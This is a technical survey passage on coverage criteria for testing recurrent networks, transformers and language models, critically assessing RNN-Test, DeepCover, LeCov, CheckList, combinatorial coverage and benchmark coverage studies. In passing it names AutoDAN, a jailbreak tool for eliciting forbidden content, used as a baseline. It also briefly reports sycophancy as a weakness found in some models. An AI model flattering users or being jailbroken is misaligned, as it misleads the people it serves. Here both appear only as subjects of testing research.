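Over all inputs, the printed formula divides the number of largest entries by the total number of entries. Every vector has one largest entry, barring ties, so for vectors of length $E$ the result is always $1/E$. The measure can grow only if the tester pools the inputs and checks whether each entry has ever been the largest at its step. Even then, each step has its own entries, so the criterion has the same difficulty with roles as unrolling.

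The other criterion, cell-state coverage, divides the range of $\tanh(c_t)$ into five sections and measures how much of the cell state falls into each. Guo and colleagues designed it to push the search towards the outer sections, which inputs rarely reach.

The tool picks states that are close to being covered and computes how to change the input to increase their values. It can combine this with an attack that raises $h_{t-1}+c_t-h_t$. In a working LSTM, the new hidden state $h_t$ tends to rise with the previous hidden state $h_{t-1}$ and the cell state $c_t$, so pushing $h_t in the opposite direction from the other two should disturb the network. For text, the tool keeps moving the embedding of one word or letter in the computed direction until the nearest vocabulary entry is a different one.

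Guo and colleagues tried this on 25 sentences for a language model, 160 misspelt sentences for a spelling corrector and 20 recordings for DeepSpeech. They measured the language model by perplexity, where higher means worse. The other two columns show the share of altered inputs that made the output worse.

| Method | Language model, perplexity | Spelling corrector | DeepSpeech |
|---|---|---|---|
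| No alteration | 150.5 | – | – |
| Random alteration | 230.0 | 64.6% | 40.7% |
| Neuron coverage alone | No altered inputs | 73.6% | 10% |
| Hidden-state coverage alone | 238.1 | 75.0% | 40% |
| Cell-state coverage alone | 237.0 | 77.8% | 55% |
| Standard gradient attack, no coverage | 240.1 | 73.6% | 90% |
| RNN-Test, attack and hidden-state coverage | 285.1 | 73.6% | 100% |
| RNN-Test, attack and cell-state coverage | 277.4 | 76.4% | 100% |

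The new criteria clearly beat neuron coverage on the language model and on DeepSpeech, but their advantage over random alteration is much smaller. On speech, hidden-state coverage alone did no better than random noise, and cell-state coverage beat it by only about three recordings in 20. The standard gradient attack, which moves the input in the direction that most increases the model's error, succeeded on 90% of the recordings with or without a coverage measure. Most of RNN-Test's success on speech therefore seems to come from its attack.

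The language-model results are also hard to interpret as errors. In one example, the tool changed the last word of "no it was n't black monday" to a dollar sign, and perplexity rose from 260 to 514. But a good language model should assign a lower probability to the altered sentence. The spelling corrector is a fairer test. When the tool inserted a "K" into "theocean", the model wrote "the cocean", although a person would probably still recognise "the ocean".

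Guo and colleagues also report far more failures on digits than testRNN. With hidden-state coverage, 70% of RNN-Test's 500 altered images caused failures, compared with 3% of testRNN's 2,000. But they ran RNN-Test on a different network and took testRNN's figures from the testRNN paper. RNN-Test also stops altering an image once it causes a failure, so the two percentages measure different things.

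Retraining the language model with the altered sentences lowered its perplexity by 12.6% on the test set but by only 1.2% on a separate validation set. The larger figure may therefore overstate the benefit.

The researchers found only weak correlations, some of them negative, between coverage and the models' performance on the generated inputs. They recommend using coverage to guide a search and judging the resulting tests by their effect on the model.

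### Clusters and final states

*DeepCover* (Golshanrad and Faghih, 2024) replaces the grid with clusters. Grid cells are the same size everywhere, even in regions the network rarely visits, and they may split a dense group of similar states. DeepCover uses the k-means algorithm to sort the state vectors into a chosen number of clusters around central points, and treats each cluster as an abstract state.

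To choose the number of clusters, the tester checks which cluster each training input ends in. Inputs that end in the same cluster should have the same predicted label as far as possible, and many inputs should end in each cluster. For an LSTM that recognises eight spoken commands, such as "yes", "no" and "stop", the best clustering had 25 states, while DeepStellar's grid had 187,660. A modified grid, whose axes Golshanrad and Faghih chose to separate the predicted labels, had 521. For a GRU on the same task, the clustering had 15 states and DeepStellar's grid had 14, but label agreement within states was 98% for the clustering and 36% for the grid. The modified grid reached 99%, but with 1,324 states. DeepCover was tested only on these commands and on digits, not on text.

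With so few states, a test suite could soon visit all of them. DeepCover's six criteria therefore use only the state in which an input ends, and some also use the predicted label. One measures how many clusters that were never final in training become final in testing. Another counts inputs that end outside the known clusters, and a third measures how many of the pairs of label and final state seen in training recur in testing. The other three are a version without labels and two weighted versions.

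To evaluate each criterion, Golshanrad and Faghih generated 1,000 test suites of 1,000 inputs each. They compared the network's accuracy on whole suites with its accuracy on the inputs that reached the part of the state space the criterion targets. They used a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, to check whether the difference was statistically significant. They applied the same test to DeepStellar's criteria.

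Coverage of new final states and of label-state pairs passed in all ten combinations of dataset, network and method of defining states, as did DeepStellar's transition coverage. DeepStellar's basic state coverage passed in all four speech combinations but in only one of the six digit combinations.

Passing this test is weak evidence that a criterion is useful. Accuracy varies more between small groups of inputs than between whole suites, so the two distributions can differ even if the targeted inputs are no harder. The test also does not show whether suites with higher coverage reveal more errors.

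DeepCover's error predictor provides more direct evidence. Golshanrad and Faghih trained a decision tree to predict from an input's trace whether the network would get that input wrong. On spoken commands, the tree had an AUC of 0.92 for the LSTM and 0.93 for the GRU, compared with 0.85 and 0.87 when they used DeepStellar's grid.

The most informative feature was the share of training inputs ending in the same cluster that had received the same label. It accounted for 78% of the tree's total feature importance, compared with 5% for the number of new transitions and 1% for the number of new states. Passing through unfamiliar states therefore made an input much less suspicious than ending among training examples with a different label.

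## How is coverage measured in a transformer?

A recurrent network condenses its input so far into one state vector, so a tester can divide the possible states into a grid. A transformer keeps a separate vector for every token and updates all of them in each layer, so a longer text produces more numbers. Testers have to decide which of these numbers count as neurons and how to combine a neuron's values across tokens. Researchers have made these choices differently, which makes their coverage percentages hard to compare.

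A transformer is a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer and a feed-forward layer. The attention layer mixes information between tokens. If $h_i$ is the vector of token $i$, the layer calculates

$$\alpha_{ij}=\mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{(W^q h_i)^\top (W^k h_j)}{\sqrt d}\right),\qquad \bar h_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,W^v h_j$$

The matrices $W^q$, $W^k$ and $W^v$ are learned, and $d$ is the length of the vectors that the first two produce. The softmax turns the scores for token $i$ into positive attention weights that add up to 1. The weight $\alpha_{ij}$ sets how much token $j$ contributes to the result for token $i$. In "The film was not good", the result for "good" might depend heavily on "not". Each layer runs several copies of this calculation, called heads, in parallel with different matrices. It then joins their outputs and multiplies them by one more matrix.

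The feed-forward layer then processes each token separately:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x)=\sigma(xW_1+b_1)\,W_2+b_2$$

Here $\sigma$ is a simple function such as ReLU, and the other letters stand for learned weights. In the common 12-block version of BERT, the token vectors have 768 entries and the intermediate vector, $\sigma(xW_1+b_1)$, has 3,072.

BERT reads the whole text at once, and testers mostly use it to assign labels. Llama 2, a family of models from Meta, writes text by predicting the next token, adding it to the end and repeating. Each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it.

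### Which numbers count as neurons

Ren and colleagues count the outputs of both the attention layer and the feed-forward layer. In the attention layer, these are the joined outputs of the heads and the result of the final multiplication. In the feed-forward layer, they are the intermediate vector and the final one. The researchers leave out the products $W^q h$, $W^k h$ and $W^v h$ because they regard these as parts of the attention calculation. They suggest that future criteria include these products, which may help to reveal errors.

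*Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) counts only the final output of each layer and reports attention and feed-forward layers separately. *White-box Testing of NLP models with Mask Neuron Coverage* (Sekhon, Ji and colleagues, 2022) counts the token vectors after each block and the attention weights. The next table applies all three definitions to the 12-block BERT.

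| Definition | What counts | Neurons in BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Final outputs of the attention layers | 9,216 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Final outputs of the feed-forward layers | 9,216 |
| Ren and colleagues | Intermediate and final outputs of both layers | 64,512 |
| Sekhon and colleagues | Token vectors at each of 128 positions | 1.28 million |
| Sekhon and colleagues | Attention weights between all pairs of positions | 2.36 million |

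Sekhon and colleagues report a count of about 0.1 million for the token vectors, but multiplying their factors (128 positions, 768 entries and 13 layers, including the embeddings) gives 1.28 million. The number of attention weights is the product of 128 × 128 pairs of positions, 12 heads and 12 blocks.

Their totals are so large because they count the same entry at two positions as two neurons. As with unrolled recurrent networks, this is a problem because a position has no fixed role from one text to the next. A 20-token sentence also fills only 400 of the 16,384 pairs in each head.

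Attention weights need different treatment from other activations because each token's weights add up to 1. At most one of them can exceed 0.5, so neuron coverage with that threshold would leave most weights uncovered in any single text. Dividing the weights' range into sections, as Sekhon and colleagues do, works better.

Measured coverage can vary considerably with which neurons are counted. Zhou and colleagues found that 1,500 ordinary prompts activated 51% of the attention neurons and 77% of the feed-forward neurons in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, at a threshold of 0.25. Ren and colleagues reported 96.6% for a broader set of neurons, with the same model size and threshold. They also used different texts, trained the model further for each task and combined tokens differently, so the choice of neurons is only one cause of the gap.

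A threshold that works for one model may also be useless for another. Zhou and colleagues set the threshold at 0.1 for OPT-125M, a small model from Meta, and at 50 for the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2. Even within Llama 2, the highest activations grew from the early blocks to the late ones, so a single threshold is easier to reach near the output.

### Combining values over tokens

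Suppose that a neuron's activations on a text of four tokens are 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.0, and that the threshold is 0.5. Whether the text covers the neuron depends on the rule for combining them:

| Rule | Compared with the threshold | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Any token is enough | 0.9, the highest value | Yes |
| Mean over the tokens | 0.3 | No |
| Last token only | 0.0 | No |
| At least two tokens | Only one value exceeds 0.5 | No |

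Accepting any token favours long texts, just as accepting any step does in a recurrent network.

Ren and colleagues average each neuron's activations over all tokens, by analogy with image networks, where testers average the grid of values that a filter produces. The mean is stable and works for every kind of transformer, but it can hide a strong response to a single word. If a neuron has an activation of 0.9 on "not" and zero on the other 39 tokens of a review, its mean is about 0.02, although "not" may have determined the label. Positive and negative activations can also cancel out.

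Zhou and colleagues measure coverage at the last token of the prompt. This makes sense for Llama 2, because only the last token can attend to the entire prompt. It makes less sense for BERT, where every token can attend to the whole text and the last one is usually an end marker.

In models that generate text, coverage can be measured on the prompt or the reply. Zhou and colleagues also measured it on the first generated tokens, but in the larger models the difference in coverage between attacks and harmless rewordings generally shrank as the reply went on. Other criteria count activity over the whole reply, so long answers can raise coverage more than short ones.

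### Counting only the important words

Sekhon and colleagues built one of the first coverage measures for transformers by adapting k-multisection coverage, whose sections they call bins. Let $W$ be the set of all bins for token vectors and $A$ the set of all bins for attention weights, and let $W_T$ and $A_T$ be the bins that at least one test reaches. Their basic measure is

$$\mathrm{COVER}(T)=\frac{|W_T|+\lambda|A_T|}{|W|+\lambda|A|}$$

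where $\lambda$ sets how much the attention weights matter.

Many words have little effect on the model's answer, so Mask Neuron Coverage uses two masks. One marks each word in the vocabulary as important or unimportant, and the other does the same for each pair of words. The metric counts a bin only when an important word or pair reaches it. If the mask includes "terrible" but not "the", reaching a bin on "the" does not increase coverage.

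Sekhon and colleagues learn the masks by inserting an extra layer after the model's embeddings and training only that layer. Training rewards the layer for preserving the model's predictions and penalises it for using many word pairs. With the layer in place, the models made the same prediction as before on 97.4% to 99.8% of test examples.

The masks reduce the numerator but not the denominator, which still includes every bin, so coverage stays low. Three sets of about 1,000 difficult inference questions together covered only 18.5% of a large RoBERTa model, a retrained and improved version of BERT. The researchers attribute this to the size of the model, but the unmasked denominator must also contribute.

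The main experiment used coverage to remove redundant tests from CheckList, the toolkit of behavioural tests. CheckList generates sentences from templates, so many of them are similar. In the paper's illustration, "We like this food" and "I liked this aircraft" add no coverage after "I liked the cabin crew", because they activate the same attention neurons. The filter goes through the tests in turn and discards each one unless it raises coverage by more than a set amount.

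Sekhon and colleagues report that this made the suites 64% smaller on average and raised the failure rate by 13 percentage points. Both figures come from BERT on film reviews. The gain in failures is also the gain at the best of ten settings for the required rise in coverage. The averages over all ten settings are much less impressive:

| Model and task | Masked, best setting | Unmasked, best setting | Masked, average | Unmasked, average |
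|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, sentiment | +13.78 | +13.51 | +1.55 | +1.10 |
| RoBERTa, sentiment | +7.29 | +6.68 | −1.85 | −1.10 |
| BERT, duplicate questions | +6.15 | +5.96 | −0.33 | −0.96 |

A tester who does not yet know which tests fail cannot pick the best setting. For tests that change the names in a text, BERT's failure rate rose from 5% to 100% at the best setting but averaged 17% across settings. Strict settings also leave so few tests that a high failure rate can easily arise by chance. In a related experiment, the strictest setting removed 97% of the tests, which would leave about 45 out of 1,500.

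The averages are a fairer guide. Deleting tests at random leaves the expected failure rate unchanged, so a positive average means filtering by coverage beats random deletion. On average, the masked measure did slightly better than random deletion in one of the three comparisons and worse in the other two.

The masks themselves made little difference. The three comparisons contain 55 results, one for each type of test. At the best settings, the masked and unmasked measures gave the same failure rate in 28 results, while the masked measure gave a higher rate in 19 and a lower rate in eight. On RoBERTa, the masked measure's average over all settings was worse.

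Training on texts chosen by coverage brought no clear benefit either. Adding 6,541 altered reviews to BERT's training data raised its accuracy from 90.22% to 90.41% when the reviews were chosen by coverage, and to 90.45% when they were chosen at random. On duplicate questions, choosing by coverage beat choosing at random by 0.07 percentage points.

### Nine criteria for models that write

LeCov, the set of criteria by Xie and colleagues, measures activity at every step of the reply. Four of its nine criteria concern attention heads. The output of a head is a vector, so the researchers reduce it to a single statistic $\kappa$, which may be the mean, the variance, the skewness (how lopsided the values are) or the kurtosis (how extreme the outlying values are). They then apply k-multisection coverage to this statistic. If $H$ is the set of heads, $\phi_a^t(x)$ the output of head $a$ at step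 $t$, and $S_i^a$ the sections for that head, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}_\kappa(T)=\frac{\sum_{a\in H}|\{i:\ \exists x\in T,\ \exists t,\ \kappa(\phi_a^t(x))\in S_i^a\}|}{k\,|H|}$$

These statistics don't depend on which entry has which value. For example, the head outputs (0.8, 0.1, 0.1, 0.0) and (0.0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.8) have the same mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis, even though later layers may process them differently.

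Three more criteria count feed-forward neurons. Instant coverage counts a neuron if it exceeds a threshold $h$ at any step, and frequent coverage counts it only if it does so at more than $r$ steps of the same reply:

$$\mathrm{IHNC}(T)=\frac{|\{n:\ \exists x\in T,\ \exists t,\ \phi_n^t(x)>h\}|}{|N|}$$

$$\mathrm{FHNC}(T)=\frac{|\{n:\ \exists x\in T,\ |\{t:\ \phi_n^t(x)>h\}|>r\}|}{|N|}$$

If the four activations in the earlier example came from four steps of a reply, the neuron would count as covered under instant coverage with $h=0.5$ but not under frequent coverage with $r=1$. Under a third criterion, a neuron counts as covered if it ranks among the top $k$ in its layer at any step.

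The last two criteria measure the model's uncertainty. One uses the entropy of the next-token probabilities, $-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$, which is low when the model strongly favours one token. The other uses the average likelihood of the output. Each divides a single range into $k$ sections for the whole model, so neither tracks individual neurons.

Xie and colleagues first checked whether more varied questions raise coverage. They took 100 seed questions from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and altered them to make 1,000 prompts. The table shows the coverage of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with seeds from one category of question and with seeds from all categories.

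| Criterion | One category | All categories |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, mean | 8.0% | 9.4% |
| Attention, variance | 6.5% | 8.9% |
| Attention, kurtosis | 18.3% | 29.3% |
| Attention, skewness | 9.2% | 19.1% |
| Neurons, instant | 90.8% | 99.6% |
| Neurons, top-k | 18.8% | 32.1% |
| Neurons, frequent | 70.1% | 77.6% |
| Uncertainty, entropy | 72.8% | 85.3% |
| Uncertainty, likelihood | 32.5% | 57.0% |

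Every criterion rose with the variety of the questions, but instant coverage started at 91% and had little room to rise. It started that high because a neuron counts as covered if it exceeds the threshold at least once across all the replies. Attention skewness and top-k coverage separated the two suites much more clearly.

The researchers then tried using the criteria to decide which tests to run first. They ranked each prompt by the coverage it achieved alone and compared the ranking with four others, including a random one. The results varied widely. When Vicuna, a chat model built on Llama, answered factual questions from Google searches, frequent coverage had an average error of 0.48, compared with about 0.56 for random order. On prompts that might elicit toxic text, all three neuron criteria had errors of about 0.95, compared with 0.84 for random order, while attention kurtosis did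 slightly better than random. A longer reply gives a prompt more steps in which to raise coverage, so the ranking may partly favour prompts that get long answers.

Across four datasets, coverage-guided generation with the LeCov criteria found failures in an average of 76% of tests on Llama 2 and 49% on Vicuna, compared with 57% and 43% for the other methods. On the factual questions with Llama 2, the failure rate was 86% with instant coverage and 60% with a search that kept altered prompts at random. The random search is the most useful comparison because it differs only in how it chooses which prompts to keep. The other two comparison methods were versions of AutoDAN, a tool for getting models to produce forbidden content, so they are weaker baselines for factual questions.

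These success rates do not show how many failures the alterations caused. Llama 2 gives wrong answers to many unaltered factual questions, so some failures on altered questions may repeat those mistakes. Others may be false alarms caused by LeCov's random deletions and swaps.

Instant coverage was the best guide in six of the eight pairings of model and dataset, which is also puzzling. Because it starts above 90%, the search soon stops adding new seeds and should spend most of its time on the original questions. Its success may have come from keeping few altered prompts rather than from choosing the right ones. Comparing it with a random search that kept equally few would test this.

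### What coverage costs

Every measure requires running the model on each test, but the amount of work after that varies greatly. The next table shows how many things a tester must track under each measure for a layer of 4,096 neurons, the width of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

| Measure | What the tester tracks | Number of items |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | Each neuron | 4,096 |
| k-multisection, $k=100$ | Each section of each neuron | 409,600 |
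| NLC | The covariance of each pair | 8.4 million |
| Three-way combinations | On-off patterns of any three neurons | 92 billion |
| Paths through three layers | On-off patterns of one neuron per layer | 550 billion |

Ren and colleagues class the first three as polynomial and the last two as exponential. For the last two, the number of patterns grows exponentially with the length of the combination. A fourth neuron multiplies the number of combination patterns by about 2,000, and a fourth layer multiplies the number of path patterns by 8,192.

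Polynomial growth can also make a criterion impractical. One early criterion, modelled on the avionics rule, requires finding pairs of tests in which a single neuron changes sign and flips a neuron in the next layer. By Ren and colleagues' formula, the number of operations grows with the square of both the number of tests and the number of neurons, so 5,000 tests and 100,000 neurons require about $2.5\times10^{17}$ operations.

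For measures based on training ranges, the tester must first run the training data through the model. This is easy with 60,000 digits, but Llama 3.1 was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. Zhou and colleagues therefore reject k-multisection, boundary and strong-activation coverage for large language models. They keep neuron coverage, top-k coverage, the number of distinct top-k patterns, TensorFuzz regions, and NLC without its initial pass over the training data.

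Ren and colleagues nevertheless used all three range-based criteria. They had trained each model further on a particular task, such as classifying film reviews, so they could take the ranges from that task's data. But 5,000 ordinary test texts gave a boundary coverage of 45% to 50%, compared with 2.8% for the photo classifier VGG-19 in the original image study. If ordinary texts fall outside the recorded ranges so often, the ranges are probably too narrow, and boundary coverage is a poor indicator of whether an input is unusual. Ren and colleagues call for better ways to choose representative data for setting the ranges.

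Storage can also run out. Zhou and colleagues used 5.2 terabytes to save the internal states for 8,000 queries, or about 650 megabytes per query. They estimated that these queries were 0.0002% of the training data. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the final outputs of all attention and feed-forward layers total 262,144 numbers per token. At two bytes each, they take about half a megabyte, so a text of 1,000 tokens takes about half a gigabyte.

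A tester who has already chosen a criterion can avoid most of this. Neuron coverage needs only one yes-or-no entry per neuron, which the tester can update after each text before deleting the activations. Saving all the activations is useful mainly for comparing several criteria, layers or tokens afterwards.

Ren and colleagues also timed coverage guidance while generating 10,000 altered texts. For classification, it took 97 seconds with neuron coverage and 265 seconds with three criteria together. For translation and summarisation, the times rose to 2,146 and 7,702 seconds, because the models were larger and the outputs longer. These times are manageable, but the largest model had only 7 billion parameters. For much larger models, the researchers suggest measuring a representative part of the network.

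Measures that do not track individual neurons may be faster to compute. *FuzzInsight* (2026), a study of coverage-guided generation for deep networks, found that such measures ran about 8.7 times as fast as neuron coverage and 24.6 times as fast as k-multisection coverage. A search aimed at sparsely visited regions of the network's internal space also reached 79.8% k-multisection coverage, compared with 75.8% for searches guided by neuron-based measures.

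### Learned features in place of neurons

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so a list of uncovered neurons does not tell a tester what to write next. Some recent measures count learned features instead. They obtain these from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a much longer vector $z$ in which most entries are zero:

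$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(xW),\qquad \hat x=zW^\top$$

Training minimises $\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$. The first term keeps the reconstruction $\hat x$ close to the original $x$, and the second keeps most features switched off. Each remaining feature tends to respond to something people can describe, such as legal language or an insult.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, base a coverage measure on these features. They take the highest value of each feature over the tokens of a text and compare it with a threshold, so one token is enough. A language model then reads the descriptions of the features and picks out those that matter for the task. If $F_{\text{ref}}$ is the set of relevant features that a large reference collection activates and $F_T$ the set that the new texts activate, feature activation coverage is

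$$\mathrm{FAC}(T)=\frac{|F_T|}{|F_{\text{ref}}|}$$

If the reference collection activates 40 relevant features and the new texts activate 30 of these and no others, coverage is 75%. The denominator contains only features that real texts are known to activate, whereas neuron coverage also includes neurons that may be irrelevant or unreachable. (As printed, the formula also counts relevant features that appear only in the new texts, so it could exceed 100%.)

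The tester can use the ten missing features to decide what to add. Li and colleagues give a language model the description of a missing feature, ask for texts that express the feature, and keep those that activate it strongly enough. This resembles coverage-guided generation, except that the search starts from a specific missing feature instead of a random alteration.

They used the method to improve training data, not to find errors. Coverage correlated at 0.95 with the performance of models trained on the data, and 2,000 generated examples worked about as well as 300,000 from an earlier method. This is good evidence that the features capture useful variety, but a varied training set is not necessarily a good test suite.

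*Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) uses sparse autoencoders to find concepts that a benchmark should include but rarely activates, and concepts on which a model does badly. In trials with five open models and more than a dozen benchmarks, the method found both known weaknesses, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and new ones.

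For safety tests, *RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tracks a few directions in the model's internal space instead of individual neurons. It finds the directions by principal component analysis of a small set of harmful prompts. Tracking these directions takes far less computation than tracking every neuron, but they depend on which prompts the tester supplies. The reference collection of Li and colleagues has a similar limit, because a feature that none of its texts activate can never be identified as missing.

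## What can a test suite cover when the model's internals are closed?

Neuron coverage and learned features both depend on a model's activations, but a company that rents a commercial language model over the internet sees only its input and output text. For this reason, Ren and colleagues could study only open models. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) point out in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* that running a large model on every candidate input may also be impractical.

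A test suite can still cover the range of possible inputs. Testers divide these inputs into kinds and count how many kinds the suite contains. Most such measures don't require running the model under test, but testers have to decide which differences between inputs matter.

### A table of abilities

CheckList, which Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced, divides tests by language ability. The researchers suggest ten abilities as a starting point: vocabulary, synonyms and antonyms, robustness to typos, names, fairness, the order of events, negation, what pronouns refer to, who did what to whom, and logic. Each ability is a row in a table with three columns, one for each type of test:

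- A minimum functionality test consists of simple sentences with known answers. For example, a model should not label "The food is not poor" as negative.
- An invariance test changes something irrelevant, such as the city in a tweet about an airline, and expects the same answer.
- A directional expectation test makes a change that should push the answer one way. Adding "You are lame" to a tweet should not make its sentiment more positive.

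The last two are metamorphic relations, so they work on unlabelled text.

Templates fill the table quickly. A template such as "I NEGATION POSITIVE-VERB the THING", with three negations, four verbs and five things, produces 60 sentences, all of which the model should classify as negative. RoBERTa can generate candidate words for the gaps, but a person has to sort them.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the sentiment systems that Microsoft, Google and Amazon sold in November 2019, along with BERT and RoBERTa models trained on film reviews. The next table shows some of the failure rates.

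| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor" | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 13.2% | 2.6% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% | 7.2% |
| "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it" | 41.0% | 36.6% | 42.2% | 18.8% | 11.0% |
| Change a place name | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 7.6% | 6.4% |
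| Add a negative phrase | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| Swap two neighbouring letters | 5.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% | 5.2% | 3.8% |

The researchers chose to print tests with high failure rates, and the systems are seven years old, so these figures don't show how well sentiment analysis works in general or today. They do show that a model can have high accuracy on ordinary sentences and still fail most tests of a specific kind. BERT was right on 91.5% of the ordinary film-review sentences that contained a negation, but it failed 84.8% of the tests in which the negation came at the end.

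The first two rows of results both belong to the cell of CheckList's table for minimum functionality tests of negation. Microsoft's system failed 18.8% of one kind of test and all of the other. A tester who wrote only the first kind would have filled the cell but missed the worse problem.

Even so, the list of abilities seems to help people find bugs. Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 participants two hours to test a BERT model that detects duplicate questions. Those without help tested 3.2 abilities on average and found 2.2 bugs that they considered worth investigating. Those given the list tested 7.5 abilities and found 5.5 bugs. A third group also received the template tools, which raised the number of sentences per test from 5 to 198, but they found only slightly more bugs (6.2). Most of the benefit therefore came from thinking of more kinds of test. With six people in each group, this is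 modest evidence that broader coverage finds more errors.

*AutoTestForge* (2025) describes later work that uses this approach. HateCheck applies it to hate speech detectors, another project applies it to clinical models, and M2C extends it to features of 12 diverse languages. Writing templates takes a lot of work, so TestAug and SynthEval use language models to help. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) applies this style of testing to in-context learning, in which a language model learns a task from examples in its prompt.

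### Combinations of features

AutoTestForge also notes that CheckList has difficulty capturing how abilities interact. A model may cope with negation and with questions but fail on a negated question. Combinatorial coverage addresses this by counting combinations of features. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines it as the share of valid combinations of $t$ feature values that appear in a set. If there are $n$ features with $\alpha$ possible values each, and the tester looks at $k$ features at a time, then

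$$\mathrm{COV}_k(T)=\frac{\text{number of }k\text{-feature combinations in }T}{\binom{n}{k}\,\alpha^k}$$

Suppose that a tester records four yes-or-no features of each sentence. There are $2^4=16$ full combinations, and covering them all takes 16 sentences. There are more pairwise combinations, 24, because the four features form six pairs and each pair has four combinations of values. But every sentence covers six of these at once, so five sentences are enough:

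| Sentence | Negation | Past tense | Question | Names a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The food is good. | No | No | No | No |
| Did Anna like the food? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Doesn't Anna like the food? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Anna didn't like the food. | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Wasn't the food good? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The sentences achieve 100% pairwise coverage because all four combinations of yes and no appear in any two columns. They cover 20 of the 32 three-way combinations and five of the 16 four-way combinations. One of the missing four-way combinations is a plain negated statement in the present tense, "The food is not good", so a suite with full pairwise coverage can still omit an obvious test of negation.

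Karbasizadeh, Faghih and Golshanrad (2024), in *Effective Black Box Testing of Sentiment Analysis Classification Networks*, applied this measure to models that recognise emotions. Their four features are the emotions that a sentence's verb, adjective, adverb and noun express. With six values per feature, there are 1,296 full combinations, 864 three-way ones and 216 pairwise ones. (As printed, their definitions give only nouns a sixth value, "neutral". In that case only 165 of the 216 pairs can occur, and pairwise coverage cannot exceed 76%.)

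A set of 18,000 tweets was divided into suites of 200, which initially covered 62% of the pairs and 32% of the three-way combinations. A typical missing combination was a sad verb with a joyful adverb. Claude 3 Opus, a language model from Anthropic, wrote sentences to fill the gaps, which increased coverage by 14% for pairs and 18% for three-way combinations. The accuracy of the classifier under test fell from 94% on the original tweets to 88% with the pairwise sentences added and 85% with the three-way ones.

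Karbasizadeh and colleagues take this fall as evidence that higher coverage reveals more faults, but there are other explanations. They did not compare their additions with the same number of generated sentences chosen without regard to coverage. The tweets also included the dataset's 16,000 training examples, which the classifier may already have learned from. Six other emotion classifiers voted on the correct labels, and their votes may be unreliable on sentences with mixed emotions, which may have no single right answer. The researchers concede that the three-way sentences are far from what people normally write.

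### Sounds

For speech, the natural units are phonemes, which a tester can count in the reference text without listening to the recordings or running the recogniser. *Prioritizing Speech Test Cases* (2023) describes Shinohara's method for choosing texts so that a suite's phonemes approach a desired distribution, such as equal numbers of each.

The method gives a suite $S$ a score $J(S)$, which rises as its phonemes approach that distribution. It computes how much each candidate text $s$ would add,

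$$J(S\cup\{s\})-J(S)$$

then adds the text with the largest gain and repeats. If the suite already contains many "s" sounds but hardly any of the sound in the middle of "measure", a sentence with "measure" in it will gain more than one with "sister".

The sound of a phoneme depends on its neighbours, so testers can also count triphones, which are sequences of three phonemes. The word "speech" has four phonemes and two triphones, "s-p-ee" and "p-ee-ch". Forty phonemes give 64,000 possible triphones, though many never occur in a given language.

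ASDF analyzes the phonemes in recordings that have already failed, while phoneme coverage helps testers choose tests beforehand. But a suite could contain every triphone in English and still consist of one person reading in a quiet room, so covering accents and background noise requires separate features.

### A learned map of the inputs

Testers can also let a network find the features. A variational autoencoder compresses each input into a few numbers, called latent variables, and learns to rebuild the input from them. Training keeps each latent variable's distribution close to a standard bell curve, so testers know which range to divide. *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* (2020) divides each of $\kappa$ latent variables into $k$ equally probable sections and requires at least one test in each of the $k^\kappa$ combinations.

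Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023) also count smaller combinations in *Input Distribution Coverage*. In one example, the autoencoder uses six numbers to describe each 4,096-pixel picture of a simple shape. Five correspond roughly to horizontal position, vertical position, size, rotation and shape. The sixth encodes nothing, so the tester can ignore it. Dividing each of the five features into three sections would give 243 full combinations and 90 pairwise ones.

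The method discards inputs that are too unlike the training data before counting. Neuron coverage has no such filter, so a garbled picture can increase the neuron coverage score.

For text, testers can cluster documents by meaning. *Coverage, Not Averages* (2026) does this for search benchmarks and measures the share of clusters that at least one test query covers. For NFCorpus, a medical collection, the share was 51%. The uncovered clusters mostly concerned methods, such as statistics and clinical trial design, and contained more than 1,700 documents. A search system could fail on all of these documents without lowering its score. A similar number of queries chosen for coverage reached 90% of the clusters.

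One query per cluster is a weak standard, however. In the original benchmark, clusters with at least five queries held only 11% of the documents. The new queries raised this share to 53%.

### How much of a field a benchmark covers

Researchers have recently measured how much of a list of skills or topics language-model benchmarks cover. In *SkillEval*, Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model list the skills required by each of 9,523 questions from five benchmarks, then merged the resulting 13,276 descriptions into 100 skills. Human annotators agreed with 83.6% of a sample of the assignments. Of the 100 skills, 36% had fewer than ten questions each. The researchers chose the number of skills, and coverage would look thinner with 500 narrower ones.

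*From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026) divides language-model abilities into 91 subskills and finds that a domain can appear well covered when most studies test a single subskill. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) sorts 194,955 benchmark questions by the risk categories of the European Union's AI Act and finds that they cover a few behavioural tendencies extensively but leave important capabilities almost untested.

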